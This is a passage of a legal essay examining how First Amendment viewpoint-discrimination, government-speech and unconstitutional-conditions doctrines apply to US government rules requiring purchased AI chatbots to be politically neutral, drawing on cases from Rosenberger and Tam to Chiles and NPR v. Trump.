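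Scalia allowed governments to ban some speech within a category and leave the rest alone. A state may choose to ban only the most lewd obscenity, because lewdness is the reason it can ban obscenity at all, and choosing on that ground threatens no idea. St. Paul could not use this argument. Its lawyers had written that the city needed a law aimed at particular content to show minority groups that the majority did not condone group hatred. Scalia thought such statements confirmed that the city was targeting a message.

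### Offensive trademarks

Rules against offensive speech are harder to classify because they can apply to everyone. Simon Tam's Asian-American rock band called itself The Slants to reclaim a slur. The Patent and Trademark Office refused to register the name, citing a statute that barred the registration of marks that disparage people, institutions or beliefs. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the government argued before the Supreme Court that the statute was neutral because it covered insults to any group.

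None of the eight justices who took part accepted this, but they split evenly between two explanations. Justice Samuel Alito conceded that the statute covered insults to Democrats and Republicans equally, but he still found it viewpoint-based because "Giving offense is a viewpoint." That is not a very good explanation, because taken literally it could turn almost any rule about manners into viewpoint discrimination.

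Kennedy's explanation is more useful. He asked whether, within a given subject, the government had disfavoured some messages because of the views they expressed. The subject here was people, institutions and beliefs, and an applicant could register a mark that praised them but not one that insulted them. He pointed out that, by the government's reasoning, a law that let people praise public officials but not condemn them would be neutral. The government also argued that it had considered only how an audience would react and had nothing against Tam's opinions. Kennedy rejected this too, writing that viewpoint discrimination can occur without an intent to suppress the speaker's beliefs.

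Two years later, the justices considered a ban on "immoral or scandalous" trademarks in *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019). The office had used it to refuse FUCT, the name of Erik Brunetti's clothing brand. Brunetti won by six votes to three, SCOTUSblog reported. Kagan wrote for the majority that the ban favoured ideas in line with conventional morality over ideas hostile to it. For example, the office had refused "You Can't Spell Healthcare Without THC" for a pain-relief product but registered a slogan that began "Say No to Drugs".

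The government asked the Court to read the ban as covering only vulgar marks, whatever opinion they expressed. The majority replied that this would mean writing a new statute. The three dissenters would have accepted a narrow reading of "scandalous", so the disagreement was over what the statute meant. Whether Congress could explicitly ban profane trademarks remains open. In *Iancu v. Brunetti, No. 18–302* (2019), the trademark scholar Rebecca Tushnet noted that all nine justices agreed about "immoral". She also thought the majority had retreated from treating a refusal to register as a penalty rather than a withheld benefit, a distinction that matters for contracts.

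The government finally won a trademark case in *Vidal v. Elster* (2024). Steve Elster wanted to register "Trump too small" for shirts and hats. The trademark office refused because a mark may not contain a living person's name without that person's written consent, and all nine justices upheld the refusal. The rule is content-based, since an examiner has to look for a name, but it is viewpoint-neutral because it applies to flattering, critical and neutral uses alike. For example, the office had also turned down "I Stump for Trump".

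Elster argued that the rule favoured flattery in practice, because people consent to praise more readily than to mockery. This is surely true of most politicians. The Court acknowledged that a law can discriminate in practice, but did not accept that this one did. A rule can therefore hurt one side more than the other without counting as viewpoint discrimination.

The justices were less united on why a viewpoint-neutral but content-based trademark rule should be upheld. Justice Clarence Thomas relied on a long history of restrictions on names. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought such a rule might well be constitutional even without that history, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s *First Amendment Leading Case* recounts.

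### Conversion therapy and expert opinion

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. State law prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but expressly allowed them to support a minor's identity exploration or gender transition. Colorado said it was regulating a harmful treatment, and the lower courts reviewed the law leniently on that basis.

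In March 2026, eight justices ruled for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it treatment, and that counsellors do not lose First Amendment protection by holding a licence. As applied to conversation, the law let Chiles express one view and stopped her expressing another. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to review the law far more strictly.

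Most of this follows from the earlier cases, but *Chiles* also answered Colorado's argument that a broad professional consensus considers conversion therapy ineffective and harmful. Gorsuch replied that the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. If consensus were enough, a state could have used it then to stop counsellors from affirming their gay clients. So a rule that enforces the opinion of most experts still discriminates by viewpoint, even when the experts are right.

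Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting alone, agreed that the law was viewpoint-based but thought this unavoidable in medicine, because a state that sets a standard of care has to prefer some advice to other advice. She wrote that nobody would object if a state required doctors to discourage smoking and forbade them to encourage it. Gorsuch pointed out that malpractice law leaves more room for speech, because a patient has to prove an injury. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't really answer the smoking example. Jackson's point also clearly applies to an agency that buys a chatbot to give correct answers.

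Kagan joined Gorsuch's opinion and also wrote a separate one, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined. Kagan imagined a mirror-image law that barred counsellors from affirming a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, to show that Colorado's politics were irrelevant. Chiles's lawyer had agreed at oral argument that the First Amendment would apply to that law in the same way. The Trump administration, which supported Chiles, had agreed too. It did so in October 2025, eleven weeks after the order against "woke" AI.

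Kagan also said that a viewpoint-neutral but content-based law on counselling would be a harder case. She would apply the strictest review to such laws only when they raise a realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas.

### Swapping the positions

Anyone can apply Kagan's mirror test to the text of a rule by replacing the position the rule burdens with the opposite position and checking whether the rule treats both alike. Colorado's law fails. St. Paul's ordinance also fails, because it treats insults to "papists" differently from insults to "anti-Catholic bigots". The rule on names in trademarks passes.

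The test is hard to apply because the result depends on which opposite is chosen. The ban in *Tam* passes if an insult to Democrats is swapped for an insult to Republicans, but fails if it is swapped for a compliment. The University of Virginia would have refused to fund an atheist newspaper as well as a Christian one, but it would have paid for a secular paper on the same subjects. In both cases the winning side compared the excluded speech with what the government still allowed. A useful test therefore has to include the bland or conventional position as well as the rival extreme.

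We can apply it to the government's wordings by supposing that Congress imposed each one on every chatbot sold in the country. This sets aside, for now, the question of what a government may demand as a buyer.

Trump's order prohibits manipulating a model's answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI." The words "such as" leave room to also prohibit the opposite, a model tuned to insist that systemic racism is a myth. But the order names only one side, and judges often use the example in a phrase to decide what else the phrase covers. The order's definition of DEI makes the problem worse, because it includes the "incorporation" of systemic racism and unconscious bias as concepts but doesn't mention incorporating contrary ideas. The part of the definition about suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex is viewpoint-neutral, because that can be done in either political direction.

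A court could also consider what officials had said about their aims, as Scalia did, and the remarks in which Trump and Sacks singled out DEI would count against the rule. If a law used this wording to regulate private speech, a court would almost certainly strike it down.

**"Ideological dogma."** Vought's memo and GSA's June draft dropped the example, which helps a lot because the rule's wording covers right-wing dogma as well as left-wing dogma. But people seldom describe their own beliefs as dogma. An official who thinks of Marxism as dogma and free-market economics as common sense would punish a slant towards Marxism and overlook one towards free markets. The ban on "immoral or scandalous" trademarks had the same weakness, because it measured ideas against what most people already accepted.

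A defender could say that the rule concerns manipulation rather than opinions, and that a judge could take "dogma" to mean any political doctrine, popular or not. The rule would pass under that reading. But the majority in *Brunetti* refused to uphold a statute by giving it a meaning its words did not support, and Vought left "dogma" undefined. GSA's surviving phrase, "unsolicited ideological content", has much the same problem. The outcome would probably depend on how officials had used the words.

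**A duty to answer mirrored requests alike** would require a model that writes a persuasive essay for stricter voter identification laws to write an equally good one against them. The duty would apply the same way if the positions were reversed. It names no ideology and doesn't require officials to decide which side holds a dogma.

Officials could still apply the rule unfairly, for instance by testing only subjects on which they expected a left-wing lean, or by pairing a moderate request with an extreme one. Even if the rule is neutral, a developer could challenge it because it is content-based and would make companies produce arguments they might not want to make. But it is the only one of the three wordings that clearly avoids viewpoint discrimination.

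### Neutral rules and slanted speakers

The doctrine requires the government to be neutral so that private speakers can be as partisan as they like. The people who won these cases were not neutral. *Wide Awake* was a newspaper with a religious mission, and no justice asked whether its student publishers had presented atheists' views fairly. Tam chose his band's name to make a point. Kennedy wrote in *Tam* that the doctrine protects the right to argue for positions "in particular ways, as the speaker chooses".

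This is nearly the reverse of what the government wants from a language model. If courts treated a chatbot's answers as its developer's speech, the viewpoint cases would give a company that trained one to argue for a single party a strong defence against a law forbidding that. But the cases would not help anyone work out how a neutral chatbot would sound.

First Amendment cases are no better as a source for a truth-seeking standard. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. Congress had made that lie a crime, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3. The government had pointed to the laws against fraud and defamation and asked for a broader power to punish false statements. The justices refused to extend those specific exceptions to false statements in general, as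 the Court recalled in *Chiles*.

Four of the six justices applied the strictest review. The other two, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, used a milder test and thought a narrower law might survive. Congress then passed one that prohibits lying about medals to obtain money or some other benefit. A vendor that lies about its model to win a contract is also lying for a benefit, and *Alvarez* would not protect it from a fraud claim. But the case does not support the idea that speech must be accurate to be lawful.

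### What a definition can borrow

The doctrine is more useful if we compare the model to the government rather than to the speaker. A model handles requests for help from many users, much as the University of Virginia handled requests for money from many student groups. Suppose an agency uses a model to summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed regulation. If the summary includes the supporters' arguments in full but reduces the opponents' to a sentence, the model has treated the opponents roughly as the university treated *Wide Awake*. An official can check for this by reversing the positions in the comments and running the summary again.

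The cases also suggest which comparisons to make. A model that won't write anything harsh about any politician treats the two parties alike, but it favours whoever is in office. *Tam* is a reason to compare how a model handles praise and criticism of the same person, as well as how it handles Democrats and Republicans. A model might also write speeches for both sides of a debate but allow only one side to use mockery, which is the unfairness Scalia described. A model that refuses every political request passes any test based on equal treatment, but Kennedy argued in *Rosenberger* that silencing more voices doesn't stop a debate from being skewed, which is a good reason not to call such a model neutral.

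A definition of viewpoint neutrality for language models could leave out intent. Trump's order prohibits developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments, but Kennedy thought a rule could discriminate by viewpoint even if the government didn't intend to suppress speech. And a contracting officer can rarely find out what a developer intended.

*Elster* supports judging a model by how it treats each side rather than by whether both sides fare equally well. A model that applies the same standard of evidence to every claim will reject more claims from whichever side has the worse evidence, and that alone is not bias. This approach is harder to apply to a model than to a statute. The justices could tell that the rule on names was even-handed by reading it, but no written rule fully determines a model's answers, so a tester who finds an uneven result has to work out whether an even standard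 or a political lean produced it.

The comparison with government fails when the model answers in its own voice. If a federal employee asks whether voter identification laws lower turnout, there are no rival applicants for the model to treat equally. It has to describe the evidence, and a duty of equal treatment doesn't determine how. No one would want a health agency's chatbot to argue for smoking whenever it argues against it, either. *Chiles* contains no method for telling a settled question from a contested one, so a contract that requires equal treatment would need to take that method from another source.

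## Is a purchased model's output the government's own speech?

The rule against viewpoint discrimination does not apply when the government speaks for itself. U.S. Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer explained in *Shurtleff v. City of Boston* (2022) that Boston could not easily congratulate the Red Sox on a win if it also had to convey the views of disappointed Yankees fans. Voters are supposed to keep official speech in check, because they can remove officials whose message they dislike.

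Under the government speech doctrine, the government may choose the viewpoint of its own speech. If the doctrine covers the answers of a model that an agency has bought, the agency could instruct a chatbot to defend the president's tariffs, and a citizen who received a one-sided reply could not challenge it as viewpoint discrimination. Neutrality would be a policy that officials could define as they liked and the next president could drop. Some other limits would remain, including the constitutional ban on establishing a religion and the statutes against official propaganda.

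No court appears to have decided whether the government speech doctrine covers a purchased model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded that Trump's order is probably constitutional, in an article quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*. But he framed the issue as the government's power to decide what it buys, and the government doesn't become the author of something by buying it.

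### Beef, monuments and licence plates

In most of the leading cases, the government had adopted a message that someone else produced. Congress requires cattle sellers to pay a dollar per animal into a fund for promoting beef, and the fund paid for the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Some ranchers objected to funding advertisements they disagreed with. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled against them because the advertisements were the government's own speech. An industry committee had designed the campaign, but Congress and the secretary of agriculture had set its overall message, and the Department of Agriculture could reject any word of it.

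So the government can speak through text that outsiders write, which helps an agency claim letters written by a commercial model as its own speech. But the department could review finished advertisements. An agency can instruct a chatbot in advance, but it can't approve the many answers the chatbot has yet to write.

Justice David Souter dissented, partly because many of the advertisements credited "America's Beef Producers" and did not mention the government. He thought officials should have to identify themselves as the speaker, since voters can't hold them responsible for a message they don't know is official. His concern is more serious for language models. Anyone can see what a beef advertisement is promoting, but a chatbot's system prompt is usually hidden, so voters may never notice a slant.

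The next case began when Summum, a small religious group, asked Pleasant Grove City, Utah, to put up a monument to its Seven Aphorisms in a park that already had a Ten Commandments monument donated by another private group. The city refused, and in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009) all nine justices agreed that it could. The city had always selected the monuments in its park and had usually taken ownership of them, so they represented the city even when private donors had paid. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the main opinion, acknowledged a legitimate worry that officials might use the doctrine as a "subterfuge" for favouring some private speakers over others.

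In *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Texas's specialty licence plates were government speech. Texas let private groups propose designs but turned down one that showed the Confederate battle flag. The majority relied in part on the fact that a state board reviewed every proposal and had rejected at least a dozen. Justice Alito, dissenting, noted that Texas had approved hundreds of designs, including "Rather Be Golfing", and doubted that a driver who saw that plate on a Monday morning would take it for state policy. Treating a language model's output as government speech is open to the same objection, because the output can support almost any position a user requests.

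In *Tam*, the case about the band The Slants, Alito, writing for the Court, took a narrower view of the doctrine. The government had argued that registering a trademark turned it into official speech. Alito replied that the trademark office does not invent or edit marks, and that if registered marks were all official speech, the government would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently." He warned that officials could silence views they disliked by "simply affixing a government seal of approval" to private speech and calling it their own. An agency's logo above a chat window is such a seal, so a court would want more than the logo before it treated the answers as the agency's speech.

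### The flag that Boston refused

Boston usually flew its own flag from one of the three flagpoles outside City Hall, but it let private groups replace that flag for a few hours during ceremonies on the plaza. Between 2005 and 2017 the city approved about 50 different flags for 284 ceremonies and, as far as its records showed, never refused one. Then Harold Shurtleff, who ran Camp Constitution, asked to raise a Christian flag. An official refused, fearing that a religious flag at City Hall would amount to an establishment of religion.

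All nine justices ruled for Shurtleff. Breyer, writing for six of them, considered three kinds of evidence about who was speaking. The first, the history of the form of expression, favoured Boston because governments have long used flags to speak. The second, the public's likely perception, was inconclusive because a passer-by might link an unfamiliar flag either with City Hall or with the people holding a ceremony beneath it. Boston lost on the third, how far the government had actively shaped or controlled the expression, because the employee who handled applications had never asked to see a flag beforehand and the city had no written policy on which flags groups could fly.

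Since the flags were private speech, refusing one for its religious viewpoint was unconstitutional. Breyer added that Boston could change its policy. San Jose, for example, states in writing that its flagpoles are not a forum for the public and lists the flags it will fly to express the city's official sentiments.

Breyer said the three considerations were not a mechanical test, and they have no fixed weights. The Boston Bar Association's *Supreme Court Muddies the Waters Around the Government Speech Doctrine* compares the cases. The trademark office in *Tam* had reviewed and rejected proposals much as Texas had, but its marks were private speech because history and public perception supported that conclusion. In *Shurtleff*, those two considerations leaned towards government speech, but the government's lack of control outweighed them. When the considerations conflict, it is hard to predict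 which one a court will find decisive.

Alito, joined by two other justices, thought the three considerations could mislead judges. He argued that control is an odd sign of authorship because censors have it too. Britain's Lord Chamberlain once licensed plays and refused several by George Bernard Shaw, but nobody would say that his approval made a play the government's speech. Alito preferred to ask whether the government was purposefully expressing "a message of its own" through people authorised to speak for it, without restricting private speech.

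### One model in three jobs

Suppose an agency buys one model and uses it to draft letters, run a benefits chatbot on its website, and help its staff with general research.

The letters are the easy case because all three considerations point to government speech. Officials have always written to the public, often using text that somebody else drafted. The recipient sees the agency's letterhead and an official's signature. The official can rewrite or discard the draft before signing. The letters would pass Alito's test as well. The Constitution therefore allows the agency to send letters that argue for its own minimum wage policy, even though a private company trained the model that wrote them.

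This is a little less certain if staff stop reading the drafts and the system sends thousands of letters by itself. The agency would then know roughly as little about each letter as Boston's employee knew about the flags. But a court would probably still treat the letters as the agency's speech, because the agency chose to send them and set their purpose, and no outside group had asked to use its letterhead.

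The benefits chatbot is harder to classify because people can ask it anything. When an applicant asks about the income limit for a programme, the chatbot provides information that clerks and leaflets have long provided, under the agency's name. If the agency has supplied the eligibility rules and told the model to answer only from them, the agency also has a good deal of control over the answer, which is very likely government speech. But the applicant may then ask whether it is fair to make people work for benefits. If the agency never considered such questions, the model's reply reflects the developer's choices in post-training. The public may still assume the agency is speaking, but Alito warned in *Shurtleff* that people can wrongly attribute private speech to the government.

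An agency could follow San Jose and state in writing that the chatbot expresses its official position. But it may not want to take responsibility for every mistake the model makes. It could instead warn users that answers "may be wrong and are not official guidance." That would protect it from this responsibility but make it harder to argue later that the answers were its own speech.

The same chatbot could also help private people speak, for example if the agency invited the public to use it to write comments on a proposed regulation. Each comment would be the citizen's speech, even if the model supplied most of the words. If the chatbot polished supporters' comments but refused to help opponents, owning the chatbot would not exempt the agency from the rule against viewpoint discrimination.

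The research assistant is the least clear of the three cases. Staff might use it to summarise studies or list objections to a draft rule. Governments have long bought reference works for their employees, but an encyclopaedia on an agency's shelf is not the agency's speech. The public never sees the assistant's answers and so forms no view about who is speaking. The agency doesn't review the answers or expect them to express its policies. On Breyer's approach, the answers are probably not government speech, at least until an official copies one into a report.

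The Constitution might still not require the assistant to be neutral. The viewpoint cases protect people whose speech the government has burdened, and it is hard to find anyone like that here. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, so a staff member who dislikes the assistant's politics has a weak claim. The developer has a stronger one if the model's answers are the developer's speech.

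### Buying other people's words

A language model resembles a library in some ways. The buyer acquires material that other people wrote, cannot read all of it, and does not endorse every sentence. Judges disagree about whether a public library's choice of books is government speech.

In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required libraries to install internet filters if they took certain federal subsidies. The filters had to block obscenity and child pornography, and protect children from material considered harmful to minors. Six justices voted to uphold the law, but no opinion had a majority. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for four justices that librarians need broad discretion to decide what is worth offering, and that strict judicial review would be incompatible with that discretion. He did not say that a library's collection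 was government speech.

The filters were a lot like a purchased language model. Libraries bought them from companies that kept their lists of blocked sites secret, and the software blocked many harmless pages by mistake. Rehnquist thought these mistakes were tolerable because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a page. That remedy works only when people know something is missing. A federal employee who reads a fluent summary isn't told when the model has left out the best argument on one side.

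In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered whether a public library's choice of books is government speech. Officials in a Texas county had removed 17 books from its public libraries, including books on racism and gender identity, and patrons sued. All 17 active judges heard the case and ruled 10–7 that patrons have no First Amendment right to receive particular books from a public library. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seven Fifth Circuit Judges on Public Library Selection and Curation Decisions* (2025) explains that only seven of those ten judges also held that a library's choice of books is government speech. That reasoning is not binding precedent because seven is not a majority of the 17.

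Judge Kyle Duncan, who wrote for the seven, compared the library with the park in *Summum*. A library that selects books tells the public, "These books are worth reading." It does not adopt their views, so a library that stocks *Mein Kampf* isn't praising Hitler. Duncan also argued that librarians have always taken sides. Novels made up only 2% of one New Hampshire town library's collection in 1834, because many educators thought them harmful. An official Texas guide now tells librarians to weed out books with biased or sexist views.

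The seven dissenters said that none of Breyer's considerations supported treating a library's choices as government speech. Judge Stephen Higginson called the majority's ruling on the right to receive books a "Trojan horse" for a government speech argument that could not win a majority on its own. The patrons also argued in their *Petition For A Writ Of Certiorari* (2025) that a library's choices are not government speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

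The Eighth Circuit had taken the opposite view in 2024. Iowa had banned school libraries from holding books that describe sex acts, and Education Week (2024) reported that the judges rejected the state's defense that the ban was government speech. They thought that a government speaking through such a varied collection would be babbling, as Alito had said of trademarks. Duncan replied that the judges should have looked at the act of choosing the books rather than the words in them.

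The same court has since weakened its position. In April, in *Penguin Random House, LLC v. Robbins* (2026), three Eighth Circuit judges wrote that the earlier ruling had only "expressed doubts" about government speech, and they left the question open. They lifted the order blocking Iowa's ban because they held that a school library is at least "school-sponsored" speech, which officials may restrict for legitimate educational reasons. That category falls between private and official speech. A similar category might suit a benefits chatbot, which carries an agency's name without always expressing its message, but the rule comes from cases about schools, and no court seems to have extended it to an ordinary agency.

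Florida has taken the argument for government speech much further. According to Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is 'Government Speech,' Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026), two appeals judges asked the state's lawyers whether a school library could stock only Republican authors, and the lawyers said it could. By the same reasoning, the Constitution would allow an agency to buy a model that its developer had tuned to favour Republicans, although Trump's order forbids it.

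Even the seven judges' reasoning would not make everything a purchased model writes government speech. Duncan distinguishes choosing a book from adopting its contents, which suggests that an agency speaks, if at all, when it selects one model over another. The agency could then reject a model for leaning too far left, and the research assistant's answers would still not be government speech. The analogy to books also weakens when the government asks for changes. A librarian takes a book as the publisher printed it, but GSA's clause requires efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model in a certain way, which is closer to asking the publisher for a new edition.

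### Whether a model's output is anyone's speech

A developer that objects to such changes must show that they affect its own speech. Its best precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a majority that a company expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards. She said it was not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. Three justices considered this part of her opinion non-binding.

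The argument extends fairly naturally to a developer's choices in post-training. But Kagan did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, also questioned whether a company would still be making an expressive choice if it told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool determine which posts were hateful.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, relied on Barrett's opinion. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words and, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), compared them to the dialogue of video game characters. Conway answered that a resemblance to protected media was not enough, and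 that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

Her ruling was narrower than some reactions suggested. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to a news report carried by the Free Speech Center at MTSU, and she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still not given a definitive answer. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence in a case about a shooting at Florida State University.

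Trial judges have applied *Moody* to social media in different ways. Masnick and Gellis reported that in June 2026, the Florida judge who first blocked that state's law again treated content moderation as protected speech but sent the case to trial. In August, a California judge refused to block a law on personalised feeds for minors. According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), he reasoned that such feeds are a "mirror" of users' interests and not speech. Techdirt criticised this in its headline, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), for protecting a company that blocks speech but not one that recommends it.

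If other judges accept the mirror argument, a developer whose model adapts its politics to each user would have a weak claim to be speaking, because the model looks like the Californian feeds. A developer that trains its model to follow a written set of values looks more like the companies in *Moody* and would have a stronger claim. The strongest claim would belong to a company that had deliberately given its model a political outlook, but Trump's order was meant to exclude that kind of company.

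Scholars who think the output is protected mostly avoid arguing that software has rights. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that protection can come from the rights of a model's creators, the users who speak through it and those who read its answers. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer who has worked for two groups that oppose most regulation of online speech, emphasizes readers' rights. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), he pointed out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. He warned in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that the alternative to protecting the output is letting the government decide what models may produce.

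Peter Salib took the opposite position in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argued that a developer isn't communicating a model's statements, because the model can produce almost any statement and the developer doesn't know which ones a given user will receive. He argued that the user isn't communicating them either, because the user didn't know the answer to the question they asked. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* explores a less absolute approach, borrowed from copyright, in which protection depends on how predictably the output follows from a person's choices.

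Garcia's lawyers similarly argued that speech needs a human speaker. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, they cited a 1983 ruling in which an appeals court joked that Blackie the Talking Cat could speak for himself if he had any free speech rights. The EFF answers that a chatbot's output often reflects human expression, including the user's instructions.

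Salib's argument is persuasive for a single unplanned sentence about, say, the history of bridges, but much less so for a pattern that the developer intended. A company that trains a model never to endorse a candidate may not know the words of any particular refusal, but it knows what position the model will take. A contract clause on political neutrality concerns such patterns. Megan Iorio of EPIC, speaking on the same panel as Barthold, said that some of what developers do is expressive and much of it is not. That seems right, and it suggests that courts should look at the particular training decision a clause would change.

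The right to receive information, which mattered most in *Garcia*, would carry little weight in a government purchase. The research assistant's users are employees doing their jobs. The benefits chatbot's users are members of the public, but the Fifth and Eighth Circuits have both refused to give readers a right to particular books at public expense, and a right to particular answers from an agency's chatbot would be no easier to establish. A company resisting a neutrality clause would therefore have to rely mainly on its own right to decide how its model answers, and a reseller that made none of those decisions would have very little basis for a challenge.

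## How far can a contract control what a vendor's model says?

The Supreme Court has long held that the government may not deny people a benefit for a reason that infringes their freedom of speech, even if they have no right to the benefit. This rule, called the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, stops officials from using benefits to get people to give up rights that officials could not order them to give up. A developer may therefore be able to challenge a neutrality clause in court, even though it has no right to a federal contract and can refuse to sign one.

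If applied too broadly, the doctrine would prevent the government from choosing the content of the writing it buys. An agency that commissions a leaflet against smoking, for example, must be able to reject one that recommends cigarettes. Judges therefore distinguish between conditions that define what the government is paying for and conditions that use the payment to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. Chief Justice John Roberts drew the distinction in roughly those terms in 2013, but admitted that the line was "hardly clear".

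### Clinics, welfare lawyers and a pledge

Since 1970 the federal government has helped pay for family planning clinics, but Congress barred clinics from using the money in programmes that offered abortion as a method of family planning. In 1988 health officials also prohibited staff in funded projects from advising patients about abortion or referring them for one, even when a patient asked. Clinics and doctors sued, arguing that the rule discriminated by viewpoint.

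In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold a rule that barred family-planning clinics from counseling patients about abortion in federally funded projects. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the government may pay for one activity without paying for its alternative. When Congress funded an endowment to promote democracy abroad, for example, it did not have to fund another to promote communism. The clinics could still discuss abortion in a separate project with separate money.

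*Rust* is the government's best precedent for a neutrality clause. The rule on abortion advice was one-sided and interfered with what doctors told their patients, but the Court upheld it because it applied only inside the funded project. A clause about a model that only federal employees use interferes much less.

Ten years later, the Court found a limit in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001). Congress paid for lawyers to represent poor people. It let them sue for a client's welfare benefits but not argue that a welfare law was invalid. The government relied on *Rust* and argued that Congress had merely defined its programme. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, replied that Congress cannot avoid the First Amendment by relabelling a restriction as the definition of a programme. He said Congress had paid these lawyers to speak for their clients, often against the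 government, so there was no official message to protect. Under the restriction, a lawyer could not have answered a judge who asked whether the statute was constitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, saw no difference from *Rust*, since the lawyers had lost only a subsidy.

*Velazquez* probably matters for only a few purchased models. Suppose an agency bought a chatbot to help people appeal when the agency denied them benefits, and the contract barred the chatbot from suggesting that any of the agency's rules were unlawful. The chatbot would serve the applicants, much as the lawyers in that case served their clients, and the restriction would protect the agency from some of the applicants' best arguments. A chatbot that drafts the agency's own letters doesn't raise this problem.

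The third case concerned a 2003 law in which Congress authorised billions of dollars to fight HIV and AIDS overseas. Recipients could not spend the money on promoting the legalisation of prostitution, and nearly all of them also had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups accepted the spending limit but challenged the required policy, partly because they worked with sex workers and did not want to alienate them. They won 6–2 in 2013, according to SCOTUSblog's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc*.

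Roberts reasoned that a group cannot profess a belief when it spends federal money and then disown it when it spends its own money. A clinic could move its abortion advice into a separate project, but a pledge covers the whole organisation. The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) concluded that the government has wide latitude over the message inside a federal programme but may not control speech outside it. Scalia dissented again, arguing that the government may choose partners who share its aims, and that a programme to encourage healthy eating need not hire a society of gourmets.

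Trump's order on AI does not require developers to pledge opposition to DEI. A developer can publicly defend DEI, or call the order foolish, and still sell an agency a model that complies. A contract clause that required that pledge would almost certainly fail in court.

### When a contractor's words are its work

The Court has applied the same doctrine to companies that sell services. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas and criticised its commissioners in the local press until they ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), seven justices held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation. Judges must weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services, with some deference to officials. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996), the Court also ruled for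 a towing company that the city had dropped from its list after the owner refused to donate to the mayor's campaign and backed the rival candidate.

Umbehr's newspaper columns were easy to separate from his rubbish collection. A developer's speech is harder to separate from its language model's work, because that work consists of words. If an agency cancels a contract because the developer's chief executive criticised the president, the case is a lot like *Umbehr*. If the model gives agency staff one-sided summaries, the agency has a complaint about performance, just as the county would have had if Umbehr had left rubbish in the street.

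The difficult case is an answer the same model gives to the public. Suppose a chatbot's unflattering answer about the president spreads online, and an agency that uses the same model cancels its order. The answer may be evidence of how the model will behave at work. It may also be the reason for the cancellation, which would mean the agency punished the developer for something it said to other customers. An agency could avoid much of this doubt by testing its own copy of the model before canceling.

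The justices also limited *Umbehr* to existing commercial relationships and did not decide whether it protects companies bidding for their first contract.

### The order against NPR and PBS

In May 2025 Trump told every federal agency to stop funding National Public Radio (NPR) and the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS), saying that neither gave "a fair, accurate, or unbiased portrayal of current events". The White House complained, among other things, that NPR had not covered a story about Hunter Biden's laptop and that PBS used the phrase "far-right" more often than "far-left". Trump's supporters made similar complaints about chatbots two months later.

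In *National Public Radio, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government conceded that the order discriminated by viewpoint but argued, relying on *Rust*, that declining to pay for speech does not punish anyone. Randolph Moss, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected this argument because the rule in *Rust* had set the limits of one funding programme, while Trump had excluded two broadcasters from all such programmes. The order barred even an arts grant for NPR's music broadcasts, although the president's complaint was about news. Moss found no case in which the Supreme Court had upheld executive action that excluded particular speakers, because of their views, from programmes they were otherwise eligible for.

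Moss also collected the considerations that help a judge decide which side of the line a condition is on:

- whether the restriction is in proportion to the funding;
- whether the recipient can keep its funded work separate from the rest;
- whether the condition covers the project or the whole organisation;
- whether it applies to all applicants or singles some out for their views;
- whether it is tailored to a legitimate purpose.

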